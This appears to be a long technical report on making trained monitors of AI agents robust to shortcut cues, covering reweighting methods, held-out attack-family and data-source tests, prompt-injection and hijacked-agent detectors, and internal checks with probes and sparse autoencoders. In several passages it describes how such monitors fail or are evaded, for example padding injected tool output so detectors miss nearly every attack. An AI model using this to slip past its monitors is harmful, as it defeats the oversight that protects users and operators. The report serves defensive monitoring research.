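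That work used supervised fine-tuning, whereas Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train judges that write out their reasoning. In each training pair, the worse response contained a planted cue such as length, attractive formatting or a confident tone. They report that the judges became less biased and kept most of their general ability. *FairJudge* (2026) also trains on contrasting examples, using supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and GRPO. Both papers study judges of responses, so it is an inference that their methods would also work for agent monitors.

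**Hiding the cue** works well for tags, layout and empty fields, which are rarely evidence. It works poorly for the agent's reasoning, because that contains much of the evidence a misbehaviour monitor uses. The developer also has to retrain the monitor on inputs with the cue hidden, because a monitor that relied only on the phrase "clean up" would otherwise flag nothing.

**Rewarding an intermediate decision** makes sense when a program or a second model can check a step the monitor takes before its verdict. The tool-necessity reward did this for needless searches, and a monitor could receive part of its reward for naming the deletion command.

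### Weighting the worst group

When the developer knows the cue but can't produce many new transcripts, training can give more weight to the few that break the correlation. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed the standard method, Group DRO. It divides the data into groups by cue and label, and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

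minimise over models: max over groups *g* of (average loss in *g*)

The "clean up" data has four groups: 450 misbehaving transcripts with the phrase, 50 misbehaving without it, 50 benign with it and 450 benign without it. A monitor that follows the phrase is wrong on only 10% of transcripts overall, but it is wrong on every transcript in the two small groups, so its worst-group error is 100%. A monitor that reads carefully and is right 80% of the time in every group does better on this measure, with a worst-group error of 20%.

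In practice, each group has a weight *q*, and training alternates between two updates:

1. Multiply *q* by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
2. Update the model on each example in proportion to its group's weight.

If all four weights start at 25%, η is 1, and the loss is the error rate, each failing group's weight rises to 37% after one round and 44% after two.

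Group DRO needs a limit on memorisation, because once a model fits every training example, no group has any loss left to weight. On the sentence task, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 66.4% from Group DRO when they trained to convergence and 77.7% when they stopped early. Fixed weights that balanced the groups did worse, at 64.8%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that Group DRO's gains were fairly stable across datasets, but that it needed more computation than ordinary training.

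*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to GRPO by multiplying each rollout's advantage by its group's weight. The groups are maths problems sorted by difficulty, and the sorting is updated as the model improves. For models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts was 9% to 13% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary GRPO. The experiments included no judges or planted cues.

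For a monitor, I would set the weights from each group's error rate, because GRPO's advantages on a transcript average zero whether the monitor is usually right or usually wrong. Reweighting doesn't help on a transcript where every rollout follows the phrase, because all the advantages there are zero. Training has to start with counterexamples that the monitor sometimes gets right, or with a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

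### Training twice

Group DRO needs a cue label on every training transcript. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid that by letting a first model find the exceptions:

1. Train a model briefly, so that it learns the easy correlations but doesn't memorise the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model on all the data, with each of those examples repeated λ times.

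The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (photos) | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (photos) | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

In the "clean up" data, a first monitor that follows the phrase gets the 100 misleading transcripts wrong and the other 900 right. Including three copies of each misleading transcript lowers the reward for following the phrase from 90% to 900/1,200, or 75%, which is less than the reward for careful reading. With nine copies of each, the phrase is uninformative. With 50, the reverse rule, that the phrase means "benign", would be right 85% of the time, so the developer would have replaced one shortcut with its opposite.

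So λ needs tuning, which still requires some transcripts with cue labels. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 62.5%, lower than with ordinary training. But 119 labelled validation examples were enough to keep it at 86.9%. A monitor's error set will also contain mislabelled transcripts, and repeating them in training teaches the monitor the wrong labels, so someone should read a sample of the set before it is used.

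### Cues that are not on the list

A monitor repaired to stop relying on the phrase "clean up" may start relying on "tidy" or on transcript length instead. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed a shift of this kind when they trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot with GRPO. A penalty on length made its answers shorter, as intended, but also made its wording more confident and its answers to open-ended factual questions less accurate. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty, in four runs per setting.

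They also examined 30 published methods for removing such biases in preference learning. None was published with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere. They recommend measuring several other features of the retrained model, as well as the one the repair targets. For a monitor, that means rerunning all the paired tests after every repair, including those for cues that had no effect before.

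The developer can also leave some cues out of the repair and use them for testing, for example three from a list of ten. If the effect of those three on the monitor falls too, the monitor has probably learned to rely more on the evidence. If their effect stays the same or grows, the monitor has learned only about the seven cues in the repair. Neither result shows how the monitor handles cues that nobody listed, and standard repairs often fail on data from new sources.

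## Testing on attack families and data sources left out of training

Unlike paired tests, a leave-one-family-out test can reveal cues that nobody thought to list. An attack family is a group of misbehaviour examples that share a method, goal or generator. The developer trains the monitor on every family but one, then tests it on the missing family. If the monitor has learned to rely on the phrase "clean up" and agents in the missing family don't write it, the true-positive rate falls. Leaving out a whole data source can also reveal cues shared by all the examples from that source.

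CoT-Guard's test on nine unseen objectives is the closest example of testing a monitor trained by reinforcement learning on attack families or data sources left out of training. The rest of the evidence comes from probes that detect malicious prompts, small detectors of hijacked agents, and language models fine-tuned on labelled agent sessions.

### One rotation, step by step

1. Assign every transcript to a family before training, and put near-duplicates in the same family.
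2. Set one family aside, together with benign transcripts from the same source, before tuning anything.
3. Train on the rest, and choose the checkpoint on a validation slice of the remaining families.
4. Fix the threshold on that slice, for example at the score that flags 1% of its benign transcripts.
5. Test once on everything set aside.
6. Start again from the base model with the next family missing.
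7. Report every family's result, with the worst one beside the mean.

*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) gives a workable rule for step 1. In one version of their test of a malicious-prompt detector, Goehausen and Sousa kept two prompts together if the prompts' sets of five-character sequences overlapped by about 80% or more.

A developer who chooses the monitor's prompt by its score on the left-out attack family has tuned the monitor on that family. The prompt's wording can change the results a lot. *When Benchmarks Lie* tried four prompts that asked Llama-3.1-8B to detect injected instructions. Depending on the prompt, the model caught between 11% and 93% of the attacks and wrongly flagged between 0.5% and 18.9% of the benign examples.

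Goehausen and Sousa set aside 15% of each training set to choose the threshold. Over five random folds, the threshold varied between 0.20 and 0.65, although F1 stayed within 0.2 points. A threshold can therefore be imprecise even when all the data come from the same sources. They also calculated the threshold each source would need for the same false-positive rate. If those thresholds differ widely, a single threshold will work badly for some sources.

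The mean score across left-out families can hide a family that the monitor misses almost entirely. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, average accuracy over the left-out datasets was 80.6%, but the classifier caught only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Pooling all the examples hides such failures even more, because the largest datasets then carry the most weight.

Holding out each attack family in turn multiplies training time. At the speed of the balanced GRPO runs on long documents, seven families would take roughly 11 to 27 hours on four H100 GPUs.

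### What each split keeps apart

| Kept apart | Cues that the split can expose | Cues that it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts (random split) | details of single transcripts | anything that transcripts share |
| Tasks | file names, arguments and tools typical of one task | tools common to all tasks, the generator's style |
| Tools | verdicts based on the tool's name | wording, length, layout |
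| Attack families | an attack's template or trigger phrase | cues common to all families, cues for "benign" |
| Data sources | one generator's style, length and layout | cues common to all sources |
| Agents | traces of one model or its software | cues in the tasks and attacks |

A held-out split can reveal a shortcut only if the cue behind it differs between the training and test data. Zavrak's tool-name detector did much worse on unseen tasks because different tasks used different tools. If every task uses the same tools, a detector can still rely on tool names when tested on unseen tasks.

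Developers often forget to keep the agents used for testing out of the training data. *LEMON* (2026) keeps them out when evaluating a detector that uses a language model's attention patterns to find hallucinations and jailbreaks. It trains the detector on five models, tests it on a sixth, and repeats this until each of the six has been the test model.

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a shortcut by testing a detector on a data source left out of its training. They recorded agents' transcripts together with the system calls that the agents' tools made, such as opening a file. The detector, a pretrained model for tabular data, reached an AUROC of 0.874 on attack families missing from its training, but only 0.662 on sessions from a different agent. The researchers traced the drop to one feature, the number of files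 under the temporary directory. The original agent's software always wrote some files there, whereas 57% of the other agent's sessions had none. Leaving out attack families could not have revealed this, because all the sessions in that test came from the same software.

### 17 datasets, each left out in turn

*When Benchmarks Lie* (February 2026) measured how much better a classifier detects malicious prompts when its training data includes samples from the dataset it is tested on. The study combined 18 datasets totaling 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. Its main classifier is a probe, a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the user's message. Two datasets used the same system prompt, so the study merged them and left each of the resulting 17 datasets out of training in turn.

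The probe's AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where the training and test sets both contain samples from every dataset, and 0.912 when the tested dataset was left out of training. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, this gap ranged from 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B.

The average conceals large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, source left out |
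|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (all malicious) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron (all benign) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Enron is an archive of ordinary business email. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron messages when trained on others from the archive, and 17.4% when trained without them. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, which could account for small differences but can hardly explain gaps of 17 or 25 points.

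Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class, which makes an example's source an unusually good cue to its class. The gap also appeared on five datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes, where it was 12.5 points. Part of the overall drop in AUROC may come from pooling scores across datasets, because a different probe scores each left-out dataset. If one probe gives higher scores than the others, the pooled ranking gets worse even when that probe ranks its own dataset well. Such shifts would still affect a developer who uses a single threshold.

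The study also left out whole attack categories. This lowered AUROC by another 2.8 points, mostly because of one category:

| Category | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The harmful requests come from AdvBench and HarmBench, which produce similar activations in the model, so when the probe is trained on one, the other is only partly new. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving out the related datasets as well made little difference, so training on one dataset apparently did little to help the probe on another in the same category.

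Seven standard fixes changed the overall left-out score by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, far too little to close the gap. Training the classifier against an adversary that tried to recognise the dataset raised the score by 0.4 points on average, but its effects were very uneven. Three fixes gave different weights to datasets or attack categories, and all three lowered the score. Balancing the classes changed almost nothing. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered the score most, perhaps because they overlap with directions that help identify attacks. Removing them raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email injections and lowered it by 34.4 points on a set of tool-based injections.

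These were classifiers on fixed activations, and each fix received only limited tuning. A monitor whose weights change during training might respond differently. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that reweighting the sources will make up for having too few.

### Fine-tuned judges lose their lead

King and colleagues ran the family test on language models that judge agent sessions. Their 4,047 sessions contain seven attack families. When they left a family out of training, they also left out benign sessions from the same hosts. They fine-tuned three small models on malicious-or-benign labels and compared them with three larger models that they only prompted. The prompts contained 14 labelled examples, none from the left-out family. The table gives AUROC for judges that read the transcript and the list of available tools.

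| Judge | All families in training or examples | Tested family left out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.916 | 0.713 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.919 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.925 | 0.688 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.724 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-80B, prompted | 0.676 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 0.713 | 0.705 |

Fine-tuning gave the small models a lead of about 0.2, but nearly all of it disappeared on unseen attack families. The left-out scores have standard errors of about 0.08, so the remaining differences between the six judges are noise. The loss of this lead is the most relevant warning for a trained monitor, because these models read the same kind of input and learned from labels alone. However, they were trained by supervised fine-tuning, and it is unknown whether models trained with GRPO would lose as much.

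The drop in score on attack families left out of training also depends on the judge's input. When the fine-tuned models were given a summary of the system calls instead of the transcript, they scored 0.97 to 0.98 on families included in training and still scored 0.88 to 0.92 on those left out.

### A good AUROC and mostly false alerts

A detector can rank sessions well and still be of little use when attacks are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (October 2026), Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' tool calls. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the eleven varied that share. Six reported no test on data from a second benchmark or source.

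They then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, the synthetic dataset by Pinjari and Saint-Germain. One detector was a logistic regression that used the number of calls to each tool and ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of steps and the length of tool outputs. Its AUROC was 0.879. The researchers set its threshold at the score that 80% of training attacks exceeded. On test data, the detector caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of other sessions.

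At a 2% attack rate, 1,000 sessions would contain 20 attacks. The detector would raise about 15 true alerts and 188 false ones, for a precision of 0.076.

Precision also depends on the mix of benign sessions. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of the hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all the benign sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. A precision figure is hard to interpret unless the developer reports the attack rate and the kinds of benign transcript in the test.

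### Rankings that reverse on unseen tools

Abbasi and colleagues also measured tool coverage, the share of test tool calls whose tool appeared in training. They varied coverage without changing the tasks by replacing some tool names in the test data with an unknown name. The table gives AUROC for three detectors at the lowest and highest coverage.

| Detector | All tools known | No tools known |
|---|---|---|
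| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| Behaviour and tool sequence (recurrent network) | 0.936 | 0.674 |

The detectors' ranking reversed completely. When about half the tools were unknown, the detector that used tool counts had already lost its advantage over the one that ignored tool names. The thresholds also failed, with the recurrent network's false-positive rate rising from 4.5% to 73.7% when none of the tools were known.

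Testing on held-out tasks had not revealed any of this, because all the tasks in an AgentDrift domain use the same tools. The detectors' scores on unseen tasks didn't change measurably.

Most of the reversal came from the recurrent network's entry for unknown tools. No training session contained an unknown tool, so the entry had an arbitrary effect on the score. When the researchers replaced 20% of the tool names with that entry during training, the network scored 0.943 with all tools known and 0.794 with none known, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%. The failure was therefore partly due to how the network represented tools, which the researchers could correct without new data.

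A language-model monitor reads a new tool's name as ordinary words, so it has no such untrained entry, but it may still depend on the names. AlignmentCheck is an untrained monitor that Meta released as a prompt for a language model. Hiding every tool name lowered its AUROC on AgentDrift from 0.856 to 0.765. A developer could test a trained monitor for this dependence by renaming the tools in a set of transcripts, as long as the renamed transcripts still contain enough evidence for the correct verdict.

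### From one benchmark to another

In their strictest test, Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo. To check that the features could work on AgentDojo at all, they also trained detectors on AgentDojo runs and tested them on user tasks left out of training. AgentDrift has five domains, such as banking and email, each with its own tools. The first column of the table gives the range of results when one domain was left out of training.

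| Detector | AgentDrift, domain left out | AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.79–0.90 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.74–0.86 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Behaviour and tool sequence | 0.64–0.74 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embeddings of each step | 0.90–0.96 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word frequencies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

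Every detector trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo runs no better than chance. This included the word-frequency detector, which was nearly perfect on unseen domains with entirely new tools. A developer who tested it only on those domains would have thought that it generalised very well.

One language model generated all of AgentDrift, using a different template for each category of session. The token "2026", for example, occurs in 74.2% of benign training sessions and 4.6% of attacked ones. Holding out a domain does not remove these templates. AgentDojo's attacks reuse five fixed strings. A rule that flags those strings has an AUROC of 0.998 on AgentDojo but would miss attacks that use other wording.

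Length was another cue tied to the generator, as tool outputs in attacked AgentDrift sessions tended to be short. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the injected output, the detector with tool counts caught 3.3% of attacks instead of 77.1%, and the recurrent network caught none. An attacker controls the injected text and could pad it, but the researchers didn't test whether padded attacks would still fool an agent.

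AlignmentCheck did transfer. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, but not the tools' outputs, and has it judge whether the latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. With Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930. It flagged 90.0% of hijacked runs but also 17.3% of benign ones, so its precision would be only 0.096 if 2% of runs were attacks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, its estimated precision at the same attack rate was 0.320 on AgentDojo and 0.054 on AgentDrift.

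This supports testing an untrained monitor alongside every trained one. If training improves results on familiar families but the untrained monitor does better on a new source, the trained monitor has probably learned patterns specific to the benchmark. The comparison somewhat favors AlignmentCheck, because Meta had already evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo. It also tests transfer between only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction, with 392 benign AgentDojo runs. The benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks, generators and definitions of a successful attack, so the experiment doesn't show which differences made the trained detectors fail.

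### A recall of 99.98% with one pool of benign prompts

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) reports a far better result. Its system, AdvGuard, detects users who try to extract an application's system prompt, the hidden instructions that its developer wrote. AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier query if the two are similar enough, and a small neural network classifies the resulting graph. The graph records how similar the queries are, but not their words.

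The researchers left each of four attack methods out of training in turn. AdvGuard detected between 99.90% and 100% of the graphs from the omitted method, with a mean of 99.98%, and raised no false alarms.

Nayan and colleagues split one pool of benign prompts into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. The individual test prompts were new, but they came from the same source as the training prompts.

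Leaving attack families out of training can't reveal a shortcut that relies on a feature of the benign transcripts, because the benign transcripts don't change. Suppose a developer's benign transcripts all come from one logging system that ends each transcript with "session closed", and no attack transcript has that line. A monitor that flags every transcript without the line would catch every attack from the left-out families and raise no false alarms. But it would also flag every benign transcript from a logging system that doesn't add the line.

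AdvGuard's graph classifier can't rely on such a line, since its input doesn't include the words. It could rely on how tightly the queries in this benign pool cluster, and then flag a user who keeps rewording one honest question. Other tests in the paper are somewhat reassuring. On three sets of ordinary multi-turn conversations, the full system wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 3.4% of benign queries. When the researchers mixed all four attack methods into one of these sets, WildChat, the system caught 98% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3.4% of benign queries. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be about 37%. These results are per query instead of per graph, and the tests don't leave out an attack method, so they can't replace a test in which both the attack family and the benign source are new.

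The near-perfect recall may also have a legitimate explanation. If all four methods send many variants of one request, repetition is real evidence of extraction and should carry over between methods. Repetition would not help detect an attacker who succeeds with a single query or spreads queries over several accounts.

### Why a score can fall without a shortcut

A monitor may score low on an attack family left out of training because the family is hard to detect. In one attack in King and colleagues' data, a tool secretly reads credentials and writes them to a log. Neither step appears in the transcript, so no change to the training data would let a monitor detect them from the transcript. Even with this attack in training, the study's ten detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.586 using the transcript and tool list, compared with 0.976 using the system calls.

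The developer can check for difficulty by training a second monitor with some of the family included and testing both on the same remaining transcripts. The two training sets should be the same size, because otherwise the second monitor also benefits from having more data. Here are three invented outcomes:

| AUROC, family in training | AUROC, family left out | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.93 | what the monitor learned carries over |
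| 0.60 | 0.58 | the family is hard, or the transcript lacks the evidence |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | the monitor learned something specific to the other families |

The last outcome still doesn't prove a shortcut. A monitor trained only on covert deletions may never have learned that emailing a password to an outsider is forbidden. To distinguish a shortcut from this kind of gap, the developer can read the missed transcripts and run a paired test on any suspected cue. If inserting "clean up" into missed transcripts makes the monitor flag them, it relies partly on that phrase. If no such edit changes the monitor's verdict, it more likely needs examples of the new misbehaviour or a clearer policy.

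A high score can also mislead, because attack families overlap. The same credential theft can start from a poisoned file, a web page or a tampered tool. If the developer groups attacks by goal, the family left out may still share its method of entry with attacks in the training data. If the developer groups them by method of entry, it may share their goal. Running the rotation once with each grouping shows whether the monitor can handle new goals, new methods of entry or both. Families from one generator also share its style, so at least one test should use transcripts from a different generator.

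The number of attack families limits the conclusion more than the number of transcripts does. Nayan and colleagues tested about 2,000 graphs per fold but only four attack methods. If a monitor passes on four families drawn at random, the share of other families that could defeat it still has a 95% upper confidence limit of about 53%, since 0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05. With seven families, the limit is about 35%. Published families also aren't a random sample, because researchers can include only attacks they already know how to produce.

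## Looking inside the monitor for reliance on cues

A paired test covers only the cues someone thought to edit, and a poor score on a left-out data source doesn't show which cue caused it. A developer who has the monitor's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers the model computes at each token before its verdict. These may point to a cue nobody listed, such as a closing line that only one logging system writes. Most of the evidence comes from general-purpose models, reward models and prompted judges, so applying it to trained agent monitors is an inference.

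### Represented, correlated or causal

Suppose the developer finds a pattern of activations that appears whenever a transcript contains "clean up". It could support any of these claims:

- The monitor represents the cue: a simple classifier can tell from the activations whether the phrase is present.
- The cue's signal correlates with the verdict: the monitor flags more transcripts when the signal is strong.
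- The signal causes the verdict: changing the signal, with the transcript left alone, changes the answer.

Finding that a monitor represents the phrase is weak evidence that it relies on the phrase, because a monitor that reads the phrase will represent it somewhere even if it doesn't affect the verdict. For example, the models that collapsed on Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles still represented which cases were true.

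A strong correlation can also mislead. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examined a method that scores attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, by their contribution to socially biased answers. On Qwen-2.5-7B, these scores had a correlation of −0.95 with scores based only on answer length, which suggested that the method had found heads that track length. But when Alam asked the same 60 questions with prompts that called for long or short answers, length explained 1% of the variation in head scores among the short answers, while the choice of prompt explained 64% across all answers.

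Even then, it remained unclear what the heads represented. In 59 of the 60 short-answer cases, an answer was biased if it named a social group and unbiased if it didn't, so correlations could not show whether the heads tracked bias or the mention of a group. The same problem arises if "clean up" and covert deletion nearly always occur together in a monitor's training data. To tell which one a head tracks, the developer has to add examples where one occurs without the other or intervene on the activations.

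### Probes and their own shortcuts

A probe takes the activations **h** at one layer and token, computes **w** · **h** + *b* and converts the result into a probability. The developer fits the weights **w** and the constant *b* on labelled examples without changing the monitor. The developer can label each example by whether it contains "clean up", to test whether the activations represent that phrase, or by the monitor's own verdict, to test whether the activations correlate with that verdict.

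The probe itself can learn a shortcut, as Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on general-purpose models to recognise harmful requests, then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. With Llama-3.1-8B, a probe that was 99.5% accurate on the original data wrongly flagged 79.4% of the harmless rewrites of AdvBench. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, false alarms fell to 4%.

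The probe had apparently learned how harmful requests tend to begin. This doesn't show that Llama itself confuses requests about bread with requests about bombs, because the probe's weights are separate from Llama's. A developer who finds such a failure in a probe on a monitor still has to check whether the monitor's verdict fails in the same way.

### SAE features and the retention score

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate these concepts by rewriting the activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero at any one token. The SAE that *When Benchmarks Lie* used for Llama-3.1-8B turns 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active per token. People or language models work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

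Inspecting the monitor can reveal a cue the developer had not listed. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, and the feature's contribution to the score is its weight times its activation. If a feature with a large contribution responds to email headers, the developer can add headers to the cues to test.

To find features that depend on one data source, *When Benchmarks Lie* refits the classifier with each source left out in turn. The retention score of feature *j* is

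*r*ⱼ = min over sources *i* of (weight of *j* without source *i* / full weight of *j*)

Here is an invented example with three sources:

| Feature | Full weight | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding an action from the user | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| Tidying-up language | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.20 |

The concealment feature keeps at least 90% of its weight whichever source is missing. The tidying feature counts towards "misbehaviour" only because of source C, and its weight changes sign without that source. The study limits scores to between 0 and 2, so it would record the tidying feature's −0.20 as 0.

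At a cut-off of 0.5, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were source-dependent on Llama-3.1-8B, and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off matters a lot, since the Llama figure is 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama features that were source-dependent at 0.5 fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so someone checking only firing rates would have accepted them as good evidence of an attack.

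A separate classifier identified the source of a prompt from its SAE features with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 sources. Source and safety information also overlap. The 16 directions that best identified the source contained 9.2% of the length of the safety classifier's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Deleting those 16 directions harmed detection on left-out sources, possibly because of this overlap. Deleting 16 random directions changed accuracy by only about 0.02 points.

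Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut, because the feature may detect a kind of misbehaviour that only one source contains. The source-dependent features also explain little of the classifier's failure on new sources. Deleting all 14 changed the average AUROC on Llama by 0.1 point, probably because other features carried the same information.

These results come from classifiers fitted to general-purpose models, not to monitors trained by reinforcement learning. To use the score on a monitor, the developer should fit the classifier to the monitor's verdicts instead of the true labels, because weights fitted to the true labels show which features would help to detect misbehaviour, and the monitor may use different ones.

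### Changing a feature and measuring the verdict

Once a feature is under suspicion, the developer can test whether it affects the verdict:

1. Choose the feature on one set of transcripts and keep another set for the test.
2. Run the monitor on each test transcript and record its probability of misbehaviour.
3. Run it again, replacing the feature's activation at every token with its average on ordinary transcripts.
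4. Record the change in probability and in the number of flags.
5. Do the same with random features from the same layer that are active about as often.
6. Repeat the test on transcripts that contain misbehaviour but not the cue.

The monitor from the earlier paired test flagged 8 of 200 benign transcripts without "clean up" and 52 with it. Invented results for the internal test might look like this:

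| Feature replaced | Benign with the phrase, flagged | Misbehaving without the phrase, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52/200 | 138/200 |
| "Clean up" feature | 20/200 | 136/200 |
| Random feature (average of 100) | 50/200 | 137/200 |

Replacing the "clean up" feature removes 32 flags, while replacing a random feature removes 2, so the "clean up" feature accounts for about 30 of the 44 extra flags. Detection of real misbehaviour hardly changes. If it had fallen to 90, the feature would also carry evidence of real misbehaviour, and deleting it would be a bad way to fix the monitor.

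Setting the feature to zero is simpler but can push the model into a state it never reaches on real text. For this reason, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of refusals in models that read images and text, replaces each candidate neuron's value with its average on safe queries. It also compares the candidates with 300 control neurons and corrects for the number of candidates tested.

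The developer should count unreadable verdicts separately. In one of Alam's tests, disabling a set of attention heads seemed to reduce biased answers by 12.7 points, but 31% of the outputs could no longer be classified.

A related method, patching, copies activations from one run into another. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) applies it to vision-language models that judge whether an image and prompt are safe, using pairs of inputs that differ at a single token. For a monitor, the developer could copy the activations at "clean up" into a run on the same transcript with a neutral phrase of equal length in its place. If the verdict changes to "misbehaviour", the copied activations are enough to produce the effect. Repeating this layer by layer shows which layers carry the phrase's influence.

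### Choosing which features to test

Testing 131,072 features one at a time on long transcripts would take too much computation. Ranking them by correlation with the verdict takes little computation but is unreliable, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026) found in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They compared the predicted and measured effects of deleting single features in four combinations of model and SAE. Linear probes correctly predicted the direction of the effect in only 17–35% of cases with a nonzero effect.

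Predictions from gradients were right in 91–97% of cases. A gradient measures how much the output would change per small change in an activation, and one backward pass through the model computes it for every activation. The predicted effect is the planned change in the activation times the gradient. For example, if the developer lowers an activation by 2 and the gradient of the verdict's log-odds is 0.3, the log-odds should fall by about 0.6.

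Guo and colleagues also prove that one generally cannot determine the effect of an intervention by observing activations and outputs, because the intervention may move the activations in a direction in which they never varied across the observed prompts. The choice of token also matters in practice, because a probe that reads only the final token predicts no effect from deleting a feature that never fires there. "Clean up" may occur at step 3 of a transcript while the verdict comes after step 40, so such a probe could miss the relevant feature. Gradients are accurate only for fairly small changes, so the developer should use them to select perhaps 50 features for the full test.

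### Interventions on judges and reward models

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough internal study of surface cues in judges. It covers seven models prompted to score answers from 1 to 10 and examines the activations of three of them. The researchers added cues without changing an answer's content. One type of cue, which included a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 1.56 points on average.

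The researchers took cases where a cue changed the score and computed the typical shift in activations. Adding this shift to the activations for a clean answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from those for a biased answer brought the score back near its original level. Random shifts of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect. Shifts taken from a different cue had an effect between the two, so the original shift may partly reflect a general tendency to score lower.

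Xu and colleagues claim only that the shift is sufficient to change scores. Restoring a score by subtracting the shift doesn't prove that the cue lowered the score through that shift, since the subtraction might raise other low scores too. Still, a simple classifier based on the activations predicted which answers a judge would unfairly mark down. Its AUROC was 0.82 on three unseen benchmarks, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read the text.

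Results are less encouraging for reward models, which score chatbot responses for training. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for neurons whose activations correlated with length, bold text and three other style cues, and replaced those activations with their medians. On pairs where the better response was the shorter one, the accuracy of the model FsfairX rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%. A simple length penalty raised it to 85.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs where the better response was longer. The neurons that correlated best with length seem to have contributed little to the length bias, which is consistent with Guo and colleagues' warning about correlations.

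### Comparing the monitor before and after reinforcement learning

A feature that affects the monitor's verdict may already have affected it before training. To find which effects reinforcement learning strengthened, the developer can compare the starting model with the trained monitor on the same transcripts.

Features from two separately trained SAEs don't correspond to each other, so researchers use a crosscoder, an SAE trained on both models' activations. Each feature has one output vector per model, and the relative lengths of these vectors show which model uses the feature more. If the trained model's vector is three times as long as the other's, its share of their total length is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A share of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally.

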